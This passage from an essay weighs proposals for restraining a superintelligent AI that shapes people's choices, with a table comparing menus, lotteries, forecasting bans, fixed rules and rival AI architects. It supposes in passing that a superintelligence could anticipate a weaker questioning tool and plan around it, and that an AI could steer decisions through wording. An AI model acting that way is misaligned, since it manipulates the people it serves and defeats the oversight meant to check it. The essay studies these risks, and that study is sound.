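A modest tool is also less able than a superintelligence. It can still raise a question that the superintelligence left out, which is more than the passengers could do alone. But the superintelligence could foresee the tool's questions and plan around them unless another system of similar ability supported the tool. Plural architects do best of all the proposals on the revision test because they give people another source of explanations. How well they do on the other tests depends on whether there will be several superintelligences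 and how different they will be.

| Proposal | Does the AI stop selecting outcomes? | Does the result follow the person's decision, even after the AI adjusts? | Can people revise the arrangement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete menu | Only for people who can read all of it | Partly | No |
| Required choice | No, it can choose the wording | Partly | No |
| Lots | For individuals, not for totals | Yes, along with luck | No |
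| No forecasts | Yes, if it can avoid knowing | Yes | Hardly, since they can't check |
| Simple fixed rules | Mostly, even if it picks the rules | Yes | Slowly, if they can amend them |
| Self-designed menus | Less at each level, except with people who are always easy to sway | Partly | Yes, where they notice a problem |
| Several architects and questioning tools | Partly, if aims and blind spots differ | Partly | Yes, the most fully |

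The main drawback of these proposals is that the AI gives less help than it could. Some give up little, and required choice even got more people into a pension than the old form did. Others give up a great deal. An AI that wanted the undecided pupil to eat well could arrange for carrots every day, while a fair draw gives carrots one day in three. Fixed rules don't help a person with an unusual problem, and Hayek thought a rule should hold even when its result in a particular case seems unjust. Rival architects would duplicate each other's work and might fight. The losses are greatest where forecasts are most accurate and most is at stake, which is also where an AI would have the most control. For example, an AI that has agreed not to forecast individuals won't call a woman who is about to stop taking her heart tablets, although it could have identified her a month earlier.
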